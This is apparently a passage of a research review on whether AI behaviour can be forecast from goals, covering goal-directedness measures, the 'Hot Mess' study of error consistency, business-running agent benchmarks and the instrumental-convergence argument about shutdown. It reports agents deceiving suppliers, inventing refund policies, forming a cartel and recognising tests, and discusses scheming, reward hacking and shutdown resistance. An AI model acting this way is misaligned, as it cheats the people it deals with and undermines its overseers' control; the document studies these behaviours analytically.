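Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that none of these scores can measure an objective property of a system. A score shows only how well the researcher's model fits the system, and it depends on how the researcher describes the goal. For example, when a mouse runs through a maze to a piece of cheese, its behaviour fits several goals. It may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat now, or it may be just as willing to run for cheese that it can only eat tomorrow.

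A further objection to methods that treat everything except one agent as part of the environment is that the calculation soon becomes unmanageable when agents respond to each other. If two mice are after the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends in turn on what the other expects of it.

They also don't think that looking inside a system will settle the matter, because very different mechanisms can serve the same goal. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, but it had only the raw weights, which weakens this result. Arghal and colleagues' probes, which read a model's activity while it was working on a particular maze, did much better than chance.

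A forecaster can accept the main objection and still use the scores. Forecasters need to know how well a goal fits a system's behaviour, whether or not the system has the goal in any deeper sense. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the scores as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and don't apply the scores where those assumptions fail.

This reply holds only for conditions in which someone has checked the fit. A mouse that wants to eat now and a mouse that wants to hoard will both run through a maze to the cheese, but they will behave differently in a full larder. The ambiguity that Rajcic and Søgaard describe doesn't affect forecasts in the maze, but it leads to wrong forecasts outside it.

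### From tested conditions to new ones

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, proved limits on how well a forecaster can predict an AI system from its past behaviour alone. They assumed, in the forecaster's favour, that the system maximises a known goal and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the conditions where people have observed it. Even then, the system may be unpredictable in other conditions, because its past behaviour doesn't reveal what it believes would happen there.

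In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, with the goal of having as many patients as possible recover. Two-fifths of patients have good blood pressure. Half of these recover with A, and all of them recover with B. Among the other patients, a third recover with either treatment. The AI therefore chooses B, which cures 60 per cent of patients overall, over A, which cures 40 per cent.

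Now suppose that every patient also takes a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the three-fifths who used to have poor blood pressure will respond. The AI may believe that B will now cure 80 per cent of patients and A only 20, or that A will cure 80 per cent and B only 40. Both beliefs fit everything it has seen and done, so a forecaster who knows its goal perfectly still can't tell which treatment it will choose.

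The forecaster could rule out A if good blood pressure had been more common before the change. Suppose 90 per cent of patients had it then, with the same recovery rates. After the change, B would cure at least 90 per cent of patients, while A would cure at most 55 per cent, even if it worked for everyone whose response was unknown. An AI that maximised recoveries would therefore choose B.

Bellot and colleagues prove that this holds more generally. Observing a system in more environments narrows the range of actions it might take in a new one. If the forecaster knows only that something will change, but not how, past behaviour rules out no action. These results cover the worst case, because they allow the system to hold any belief that fits the data, however odd. A forecaster who has good reason to consider some beliefs more plausible can do better, but that reason must come from something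 other than the system's behaviour.

After the newer models had passed the trading test, Menon and colleagues had them take over a portfolio from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had drifted from its goal over 30 rounds. Their instructions were still to pursue profit, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted on their own, continued in the older model's direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably went back to pursuing profit.

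Another test would not have helped the forecaster predict the drift. Menon and colleagues gave each model one goal in its standing instructions and a conflicting one in a user's message. Qwen3-235B followed the standing instructions more often than any model except the two GPT-5 models, yet it was among the models that acquired the drift.

### Whether internal evidence helps

Bellot and colleagues' limits apply to forecasts from behaviour, so forecasts based on how a system works inside might avoid them. Very small models provide some evidence for this. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small networks on tasks where several different rules would all give perfect answers to familiar examples. They then examined each network's attention patterns, which show what parts of the input it draws on. Using only the patterns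 on familiar examples, they successfully predicted which rule the network would follow on unfamiliar ones. Similarly, an economist who could see how the two firms that both charged 60 set their prices would not have needed the tax to tell them apart.

But the attention patterns did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. When the researchers disabled the relevant parts of the networks, they found that a pattern could suppress the rule it predicted. Such patterns may be reliable predictors among networks trained in the same way but fail for others. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) found that features that help cause a model's answers are better predictors of whether it will be right in unfamiliar conditions. However, that study predicted correct answers, not goals, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*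 (2026) still describes detecting failures in new conditions as a significant challenge.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of something like a goal inside a language model. The researchers gave models programming work made up of several smaller tasks, and found a few components whose output represents the next task, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. When they copied this output into a model working in a different programming language, that model performed the same task in the new language. Unlike the maze probes, this shows that the model acts on the representation the researchers found.

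However, they found the next step, not a lasting aim. They suggest that the model keeps rereading its overall goal from the written task, compares it with the progress so far and does what remains. If so, a forecaster needs to know everything the agent will be able to read, including the record of earlier work, not just its instructions. This might also help explain why some of Menon and colleagues' models continued the drift they inherited.

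## Whether the failures of AI models point to a consistent goal

When an AI model fails at a task, it may have been pursuing some other goal, or it may have made a mistake. A model that reliably pursued the wrong goal would tend to fail in the same way, so someone who identified the goal could predict the failures. If the failures vary between attempts, a forecaster may do better to treat them as random errors.

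In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same tasks many times to find out which kind of failure is more common. They did the research in a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

### Bias and variance

Suppose a man who weighs 70 kg steps on two bathroom scales many times. One scale always reads 72. The other reads 68 half the time and 72 the other half. Both are wrong by 2 kg every time, but averaging the readings would correct only the scale that varies. Statisticians call an error that survives averaging *bias*, and the scatter of the readings around their average *variance*. If we square the errors, the two add up:

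average squared error = bias² + variance.

The total is 4 for both scales. For the scale that always reads 72, all of it is bias, and for the other, all of it is variance.

Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

The score runs from 0, when a model gets the same wrong result every time, to 1, when its errors cancel out on average. It describes the kind of errors a model makes rather than their number, so a model that makes fewer errors can have a higher score. Suppose two coding models each attempt a task 30 times, and we count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0.

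| | Passes | Total error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 3 of 30 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| Stronger model | 27 of 30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The stronger model fails a ninth as often, but its error-incoherence is nine times as high. On a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so a model that improves without becoming perfect will always look more incoherent. Across many tests, error-incoherence can rise or fall as a model improves, because the model may come to pass some tests every time while still failing others every time.

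### Thirty attempts at each question

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models in summer 2025. Later systems have overtaken all of these. The tests included graduate-level science questions, 5,700 general knowledge questions, 500 real programming tasks, and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals.

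Each model made at least 30 attempts at each question. For the science and general knowledge questions, the researchers put ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and collected three answers with each set. Some of the variance therefore comes from changes in the prompt that should not have affected the answers.

On every kind of task, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question that used more reasoning than the median with those that used less. The longer attempts at the science questions were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. The programming tasks showed a similar pattern.

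This comparison doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. A short argument might plausibly support only one or two of the answers to a question, while a long argument could support any of them. The pattern would then reflect the questions more than the models. A forecaster could still use the pattern if future tasks resembled these.

A reader commenting on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical post by RobertM on the forum LessWrong, suggested that the result was trivially obvious. The reader argued that models make more mistakes on harder tasks, and there is no reason for a wrong goal to matter more on them, so mistakes are bound to make up a larger share of failures. But a model might give the same wrong answer to a hard question 30 times, and this consistent mistake would count as bias.

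A model's answers about its own aims can also vary a lot. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt. They chose this example because it was one of the most variable, but it still shows that inferring a goal from a single reply is risky.

Combining several answers made the errors more consistent. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged up to 32 at a time. As statistical theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. If bias² is 0.04 and variance is 0.16, for example, error-incoherence is 80 per cent. Averaging 16 answers cuts the variance to 0.01 and error-incoherence to 20 per cent. Averaging is seldom practical for an agent whose actions can't be undone, because it can't repeat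 an action such as sending an email and then average the results.

Letting models reason for longer also improved their accuracy, and it made the errors of every model except Sonnet 4 slightly more consistent. This change in consistency was much smaller than the difference between naturally long and naturally short attempts.

### Whether larger models fail more consistently

The effect of model size was less clear. The researchers sorted the general knowledge questions into five groups by difficulty, measured by how long one Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on the easier questions. On the hardest group, error-incoherence rose with model size because bias fell faster than variance. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

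RobertM thought the paper's summary emphasised the wrong part of these results with its claim that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". For Google's Gemma3 models, error-incoherence fell as model size increased in four of the five groups and rose only slightly in the hardest group. RobertM thought the increases for Qwen3 looked like noise.

One of the paper's authors replied that larger or more intelligent systems made less consistent errors in two of the three settings. But one was a survey of people's opinions, and the other used tiny models that the researchers had trained. The results for real language models were mixed, and the paper's revised summary also describes them that way.

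The tiny models had between about 47,000 and 5 million adjustable numbers. The researchers trained them to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface by taking small steps downhill. They let each model take 2,048 steps on its own, from thousands of starting points. Larger models ended up closer to the lowest point, and bias fell much faster than variance as size increased. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right target faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

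RobertM objected that the small models missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they were aiming at something else. This seems right, and it limits what the experiment can show. Every path in the training data led towards the right target, so the models had little chance to learn a wrong one. The maze network that kept going to the top-right corner after the cheese had moved did learn a wrong target, and its failure was almost all bias.

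Hägele and colleagues accept that this could happen. They believe their tasks rewarded roughly the right behaviour, and worry that bias would dominate if developers trained a capable model on a badly specified objective. They therefore recommend more research on *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its developers measure success.

### Ranking ants, companies and AI models

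One of the three settings, the survey, came from earlier work by one of the paper's authors. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more intelligent things behave less coherently, and recruited 14 scientists to help test this. Four of them listed 60 well-known people, other organisms, organisations and AI models. Five ranked the list by intelligence and six ranked it by coherence, with one person doing two of these jobs. None of them knew the hypothesis, and nobody ranked the list on both qualities.

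Within each category, the things one group of raters considered more intelligent tended to be those the other group considered less coherent. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed greatly in how they ranked coherence. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot experiment and acknowledged that clever behaviour might look incoherent to people who don't understand the plan behind it.

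Some of the disagreement probably came from the question, which asked both how well a single fixed utility function could explain a thing's behaviour and how far the thing was from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". Readers discussing *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* pointed out that someone with many complicated goals might fit the first description badly without undermining any of those goals. They also suspected that the raters had treated simple behaviour as coherent. An oak tree's behaviour is easy to describe, but an oak in a box with a lever that dispenses water won't pull the lever when it needs water.

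The selection of organisations is a further problem, because an organisation can become well known by being clever or by being well run, and one that is neither is unlikely to make the list. Cleverness and coherence could then seem negatively correlated among famous organisations even if they were unrelated among organisations in general.

The survey therefore mainly shows that a few scientists find simple things easier than complex ones to describe in terms of one goal. This is somewhat relevant to whether people can predict a complex system's behaviour from a goal, but it is very weak evidence about how future AI will fail.

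### Newer agents

No published study seems to have repeated the main experiments with newer models, but others have measured how consistently newer agents succeed. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78 per cent of tasks, but all ten times on only about 36 per cent. The agent therefore succeeded at least once on about two-thirds of the tasks that it sometimes or always failed. A fixed wrong goal would not easily explain why it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others under the same instructions.

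*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found both kinds of failure in repeated runs of models from 11 families. Models consistently took the wrong approach on tasks they always failed, but on tasks where they sometimes succeeded, they failed by gradually drifting away from the approach that usually worked. Even consistent failure, or bias, is therefore weak evidence of a wrong goal, because the model may only lack some ability.

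Small mistakes add up over a long task if the agent doesn't correct them. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, about 10 per cent of ten-step runs will contain a mistake, compared with 63 per cent of hundred-step runs. The mistakes will also come at different points in different runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that, among runs decided by a single first mistake, the agent never recovered in 69.5 per cent and never noticed the mistake in 38.5 per cent. In about 43 per cent of failed runs, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point.

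Predicting these failures also requires knowing why they vary. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* suggests that an agent may lose track of something it read earlier, may never look for information it needs, or may have all the information and still choose badly because of its values. To identify the first problem, a researcher could repeat the relevant information just before the decision and check whether the agent then chooses correctly. The post reports no results from this test. If repeating the information helped, that would suggest that the assigned goal predicts the agent's behaviour well as long as the agent keeps track of that information.

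### From benchmarks to future AI

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal that nobody trained it to pursue. They imagine an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, so the reactor melts down.

They originally stated this more strongly. In reply to *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one author agreed that some of their writing had overstated what the results imply, especially about AI far more capable than people. This author also regretted using the word "coherence", because the study had measured only whether errors were consistent across separate attempts. Another author defended the paper but apologised for parts of the accompanying blog post, which the team then revised.

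Researchers disagree about whether results from small or older models are evidence about much more capable ones. The author who defended the paper argued that measurements of simple systems have often predicted the performance of large models, and that they are a better guide than thought experiments. But those predictions were mostly about how fast total error falls. The split between bias and variance changed with model size in different ways on different tasks, so there is no single trend to extend. Variance's share of the error rose with the length of the task in every setting the researchers tested, which makes that increase a better basis for a forecast.

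The paper also argues that AI systems won't become reliable optimisers by default, because almost none of the possible systems of this kind are optimisers. RobertM answered, with the help of an AI model, that almost none of them produce grammatical English either, but language models do because developers train them to. The author agreed, and said the point was that developers have to work for every such property. The author thinks AI companies work hard to reduce errors in general but make no real effort to control whether the remaining errors are consistent.

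David Johnston, a commenter on the post, gave a clearer reason why variance might matter. Many people who worry about AI expect systems to become good at achieving almost anything before developers can control what those systems try to achieve. Such a system would usually know the best way to pursue its wrong goal, so it should fail the same way each time. Inconsistent failures would then be evidence against this expectation, though Johnston thought the paper's evidence was extremely weak.

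Even this argument assumes that the benchmark would show what the system was trying to do. Measuring bias requires a known right answer, so the researchers measure error against the benchmark's target rather than the system's own. Suppose a coding agent's only goal is to finish quickly, and on each attempt it skips whichever part of the task looks slowest at the time. It might fail different tests on different attempts, which would count as variance even though it had achieved its own goal every time. Similarly, a good player of rock, paper, scissors chooses at random so that nobody can predict the next move. The player would look incoherent if we scored each move against a single right answer, even though the results would look consistent over many games.

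*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) similarly distinguishes getting the same result on each attempt from taking the same steps to get there. A goal-based prediction can hold even when the steps vary a lot, but a forecaster has to know which result to check.

A schemer, which behaves well in training so that it can pursue another aim later, is even harder to detect. RobertM argued that the paper assumes there are no such systems. The author replied that a schemer would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, so it would show up as bias. This is true once the schemer acts on its aim. But if it does its best on benchmarks until then, they will record only its unintended mistakes, which may vary as much as any other model's. Varied mistakes on ordinary tasks therefore don't rule out sustained pursuit of an unwanted aim elsewhere, such as the attack by OpenAI agents on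 the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

The shares of error due to variance and bias also don't measure how much harm each does. RobertM described a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asked why its high error-incoherence should reassure anyone. The author thought such a model would be much safer, because any goal it pursued against its training would differ between copies and change over time. But the variance could come from harmless slips and the small bias from one stable goal.

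For example, suppose an agent pays 999 small invoices and one large one. It has a 5 per cent chance of sending each small payment to the wrong account, and it always sends the large payment to the same wrong account. Its error-incoherence is about 93 per cent, compared with 95 per cent if it also had a 5 per cent chance of error on the large invoice. The consistent error hardly changes the score, but it could cost more than all the random errors combined.

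A less coherent system is not necessarily less effective. Sohl-Dickstein noted that a system's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. If total ability triples from 10 to 30 while this share falls from 80 to 50 per cent, effective ability still rises from 8 to 15. One reader of the original survey argued similarly that people may be far less coherent than amoebas, but often kill them by pouring bleach down the drain, usually without thinking about them.

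## AI agents told to run a business for profit

In experiments since 2025, researchers have put a language model agent in charge of a small business, so that it acts as the firm, and told it to make as much money as it can. A forecaster has to guess the goal of most AI systems, but this agent's goal is in its instructions, and its bank balance measures how well it has done.

A forecaster who assumed that an agent told to run a business for profit would do just that would expect it to earn close to the most the business allowed, respond to costs and competitors in the direction economists predict, and lie or break agreements when that increased profit. Any one of these forecasts could be wrong even if the others were right. For example, an agent might respond to a rival's price cut in the predicted direction but by the wrong amount, and a very profitable agent might never lie or break an agreement.

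In their survey *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), the economists Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh asked how far AI agents resemble the maximisers of economic theory. The question is still relevant, but they wrote before the release of any of the models that now lead the main test of agents running a business, so their evidence about what agents can do is out of date.

### A vending machine for a year

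*Vending-Bench 2* is a test from Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI models behave when they run businesses. The agent gets $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. It searches the internet for wholesalers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the price, the season, the weather and the day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The agent is told that profit is its primary goal and that it will be "judged solely" on its bank balance after a year.

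The location costs $2 a day, so an agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days, and the simulation would end soon afterwards with a balance of about zero. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Dividing an agent's balance by $63,000 therefore gives a rough equivalent of the score that Hortaçsu and Puller calculated for electricity firms in Texas.

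The balances below are averages over five or six runs. They come from the test's leaderboard and from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Agent | Balance after a year | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |
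| GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 | 12% |

The forecast that agents would earn close to the maximum was badly wrong. The best agent made about a quarter of the $63,000 that a good human player might make. Its share of the maximum is probably even lower, because the best possible play could earn more than $63,000.

A straight line fits the best scores much better. The record has risen by about $822 a month, though Andon Labs fitted the line to scores it already had. At that rate, the record would take almost five more years to reach $63,000.

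Early agents often failed because they got confused. In the original 2025 version of the test, every model had some runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in what Steel.dev calls "meltdown" loops. The best current agents work steadily all year and either bargain persistently or find cheaper suppliers.

But general ability is still an unreliable guide to profit. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the most capable models available, ranked only 12th in November 2026. It recognised that it was in a test and recalled from the paper about it that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. An agent maximising only its final balance could have used this knowledge to set better prices. Instead, Fable 5.2 treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a set-up and a customer's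 complaint as an exam question. It also haggled weakly and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices.

### Claude's shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tried something similar with real goods. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic told it to generate profits by stocking popular products, and said it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

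The shop lost money. Claude gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, handed out free items, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss. It often quoted a low price without checking what the item would cost.

In a second phase, Anthropic used newer versions of Claude and gave the shopkeeper better tools, including a stock list that always showed what it had paid for each item. Anthropic also made it research costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and considers this one of the most effective changes. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The evidence doesn't show how much each change contributed, particularly as staff had begun to tire of pressing for discounts.

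Anthropic appointed a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to impose discipline, but this may have made things worse. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, and the shop gave away half as many items. However, Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. A 20 per cent discount on a $10 item costs the shop $2 and a full refund costs it $10, so someone who tracked only the discounts might have wrongly concluded that the business was getting stricter.

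Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". This rival explanation is useful because it predicts who will benefit from the mistakes. Claude's errors mostly favoured the customer, whereas an agent that was merely bad at arithmetic would overcharge about as often as it undercharged. The explanation also predicts that strangers could exploit the agent as easily as colleagues did. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that when Wall Street Journal reporters got a machine of their own, they manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock.

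Newer agents have not done well in real markets either. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google think up their own businesses and run them online. By early December 2026, the 15 businesses listed had made 12 sales and lost $2,742 in total. Each agent would have done better by doing nothing, although many new businesses lose money at first and some of these may recover.

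### Costs and competitors

Agents did better at responding in the right direction. One example comes from *Robber Bots* (2026), a Harvard Business School working paper by Eugene Soltes, Lukas Petersson and Harper Jung. They had 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2, run the simulated vending business for a year. Some agents worked alone, and others shared a market in groups of four and could email their rivals.

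The researchers charged the agents for the text they produced while reasoning, making thinking a business expense. Harvard's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* reports that the agents responded by thinking less. Their reasoning logs show that they went from weighing each refund request carefully to dismissing most of them, often without reading them properly. An economist would expect a firm to use less of something when its price rises. It is harder to tell whether the agents cut back by the right amount, because that depends on how much money their thinking had been saving them.

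Lower profits under competition are weak evidence that AI agents maximise profit. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) compared 12 models' results alone with their results in Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run machines at the same location. The average profit was $3,076 alone and $1,447 with competitors, and nine of the 12 models earned less with competitors. But agents that never changed their prices would also earn less if they had to share their customers, just as Becker's random shoppers obeyed the law of demand without maximising anything.

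The agents' responses to their rivals are more informative. They sometimes fought price wars, as one would expect. But they took about as many actions a day in the Arena as they did alone, and used a similar share of them for pricing. To find out whether they cut their prices by the right amount, a researcher would have to calculate the most profitable price for each agent given what its rivals were charging.

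Contrary to the forecast, Li and colleagues found that the odds of an email being dishonest or anticompetitive fell by about 10 per cent every 30 days, or roughly three-quarters over the year. Theory and experiments with people both suggest that cheating should increase towards the end of a game with a known final date, because a cheat then has less future business to lose. Some dishonest agents went bankrupt early, but this can't fully explain the fall, because individual agents also became more honest. Perhaps they tested their rivals at first and then settled into a routine. Or perhaps they stopped scheming near the end because there was little left to gain from it, which a profit-maximiser might also do.

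### Lies, cartels and refunds

Many agents in the Harvard study cut legal or ethical corners, which their instructions neither requested nor prohibited. Some refused refunds by claiming that defects were normal product variation, or invented company policies to avoid processing returns. Three agents formed a cartel that they called the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up when one member discovered that another was undercutting the agreed prices and called this a "declaration of war".

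Soltes and his co-authors describe such cases without counting them. Li and colleagues provide some counts for 2,583 emails between competitors, taken from 20 Arena runs with 13 models. An AI judge classified 12.6 per cent of the emails as containing a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to collude, and two judges from other companies gave figures of 11.5 and 10.4 per cent. Every run contained at least one such email, and three-quarters of the agents sent at least one. About a fifth of the flagged emails, or roughly one in 40 of all the emails, concerned collusion. The judges may have missed many, because in a check on 50 emails they caught only 57 per cent of those a human had marked. These figures don't cover refunds, which involve customers rather than competitors.

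Soltes told Harvard that the agents deliberately engaged in misconduct to increase profit. The evidence is mixed. About two-thirds of the emails that Li and colleagues' judge flagged contained false statements of fact, such as that the agent had already made a payment. The agent could have checked all the false payment claims against its bank records, and had usually looked at those records within the previous simulated day. Yet the judge could check 131 false claims against summaries of the agents' reasoning, and it confirmed an intent to mislead in none of them. It did confirm bad intent in 33 of 87 other cases, mostly collusion. The summaries leave out some of the reasoning, so the true numbers may be higher, but poor record-keeping could explain many of the false claims.

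Li and colleagues found practically no correlation between how much a model earned alone and how often it sent dishonest emails, though with only 12 models they could have missed a moderate one. If dishonesty were simply a means to profit, the models that were best at making money might be expected to use it most. Circumstances predicted dishonesty better than earnings did. The odds of a dishonest email were 65 per cent higher if the other agent had recently sent a dishonest or anticompetitive email, and 58 per cent higher if the sender was low on stock, although the link with stock was weaker when other AI judges classified the emails.

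More recent models have continued to deceive, but not always in the same ways. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 reached a then-record balance while inventing rival bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds. When Andon Labs tested Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 that September, none colluded, but all three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate deliveries.

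A forecaster who expected these agents to break rules for profit would have been right about the suppliers but wrong about the cartel. The profit goal alone doesn't explain the difference, because a cartel could have raised all three agents' earnings. The agents may have expected one another to cheat, or their developers may have trained them to recognise price-fixing as illegal.

### Playing the ruthless trader

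The agents may also have been playing a role. Their training text includes many stories about greedy businessmen, and the instructions for Vending-Bench 2 name the agent Charles Paxton and tell it that only its bank balance counts. A model might respond by writing what such a character would write. This would explain the name "Bay Street Triumvirate" fairly well, because a grand name doesn't increase a cartel's profits.

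Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the models that ran Anthropic's office shop in the second phase, when staff could still take advantage of its eagerness to please. In the Arena, the same model sent rivals false claims, manipulative messages and proposals to collude. Someone who knew only that both agents were supposed to make a profit would not have predicted this difference. But the two businesses also differed in their instructions, their tools and the people or agents they dealt with, so the comparison can't show that the role caused the difference.

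Experiments that change only the wording of the instructions are better evidence. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), AI agents set prices in a simulated market. When told to maximise profit, they had an average profit gain of 0.202. Profit gain is usually measured on a scale from 0 (ordinary competition) to 1 (a perfect cartel). When they were also told to avoid collusion, the gain fell to 0.000. The first figure varied widely between runs, but the extra instruction seems to have removed the collusion completely.

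Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* that machines were far more likely than people to carry out fully unethical instructions. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced such compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

These results show that a forecaster needs to read all of an agent's instructions, but they don't show that the agent is playing a role. An agent that sincerely maximised profit would also change its behaviour if its employer forbade collusion, because its goal would then be profit without collusion. To distinguish the two explanations, an experiment has to reword the instructions without changing the goal or the permitted actions.

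Andon Labs seems to have tested how agents behave when told that their actions don't affect anyone. Summify's automatic summary of a podcast with the company's Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund reports that agents behaved worse with this instruction. An agent that cared only about profit should have ignored it, because it doesn't change how much money a lie would earn. An agent playing a character might take it as permission to be more outrageous. An agent that wanted profit but preferred not to hurt people might also behave worse, because it would think no one could be hurt. This second explanation fits a line of reasoning from Claude Fable 5, shown on an Andon Labs slide published by AI Engineer (2026), in which the model wrote that it could reasonably skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation anyway.

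Why the agents cheat in the simulations matters for predicting how they will treat real customers. If they cheat because they think nobody is real, they may behave better in an actual shop, but if they cheat because it is profitable, they may behave worse as they become more skilled at business.

A researcher could test for role-playing by keeping the instructions the same and changing how much dishonesty costs the agent. Suppose a refund costs the agent $3, and refusing it has a 10 per cent chance of losing a customer worth $20. The expected loss from refusing is $2, so a profit-maximiser should refuse. If the chance of losing the customer rises to 20 per cent, the expected loss is $4 and it should pay. An agent playing a ruthless trader would probably refuse in both cases, and one inclined to please would probably pay in both.

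## The prediction that AI systems will resist being shut down

In the business simulations, a forecaster could read the agent's goal in its instructions. The best-known prediction about advanced AI is that it will resist being shut down, and a forecaster can make this prediction without knowing the system's goal. A system can do little to achieve its goal once someone has switched it off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running. More money and computing power will also usually help it achieve its goal.

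In 2008, Steve Omohundro applied this reasoning to a robot built only to play chess. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes his warning that, without special precautions, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself, and take resources regardless of who got hurt. Omohundro called such drives "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

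The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form in 2012. He argued that some aims, including survival and gaining resources, would be useful across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Researchers call this claim *instrumental convergence*.

Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that Bostrom's claim conflates what would be useful to an agent with what the agent will do. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

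### Counting outcomes

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves part of the claim mathematically. Suppose a system can accept shutdown, which leads to a single outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. We know nothing about its goal, so we give the four outcomes the scores 10, 6, 3 and 1 in random order. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of the 24 possible orders, and the system accepts it. In the other 18, the system can reach the best outcome only by staying on, so it resists three times in four.

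Any four different scores would give the same answer. The general theorem covers every way of rearranging any set of scores among the outcomes. If one choice leaves open every outcome that another does and more, at least as many rearrangements favour the choice with more options as favour the other. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense when they write that "most" goals favour staying on.

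*Power* here means how well a system could do on average across many possible goals. If each outcome's score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, shutdown scores 0.5 on average, while the best of the other three outcomes averages 0.75. Staying on therefore gives the system more power.

The theorem applies to perfect maximisers that can observe everything relevant about their situation. The conclusion about shutdown also requires them to maximise their score over the long run. Suppose a system that stays on must first pass through a waiting room, which also gets a random score. A system that maximised only its next score would compare the waiting room with shutdown and choose shutdown half the time.

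The theorem also counts rearrangements without showing how likely each one is. Suppose training made each of the six orders that favour shutdown nine times as likely as each of the other 18. The odds would then be 54 to 18 in favour of shutdown, so three systems in four would accept it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some goals are more likely than others because designers try to specify good ones. But they think it may be hard to specify goals that don't reward harmful kinds of power-seeking.

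They offer only a conjecture about resources: that far-sighted systems will tend to accumulate them at the expense of others.

### Objections to the counting argument

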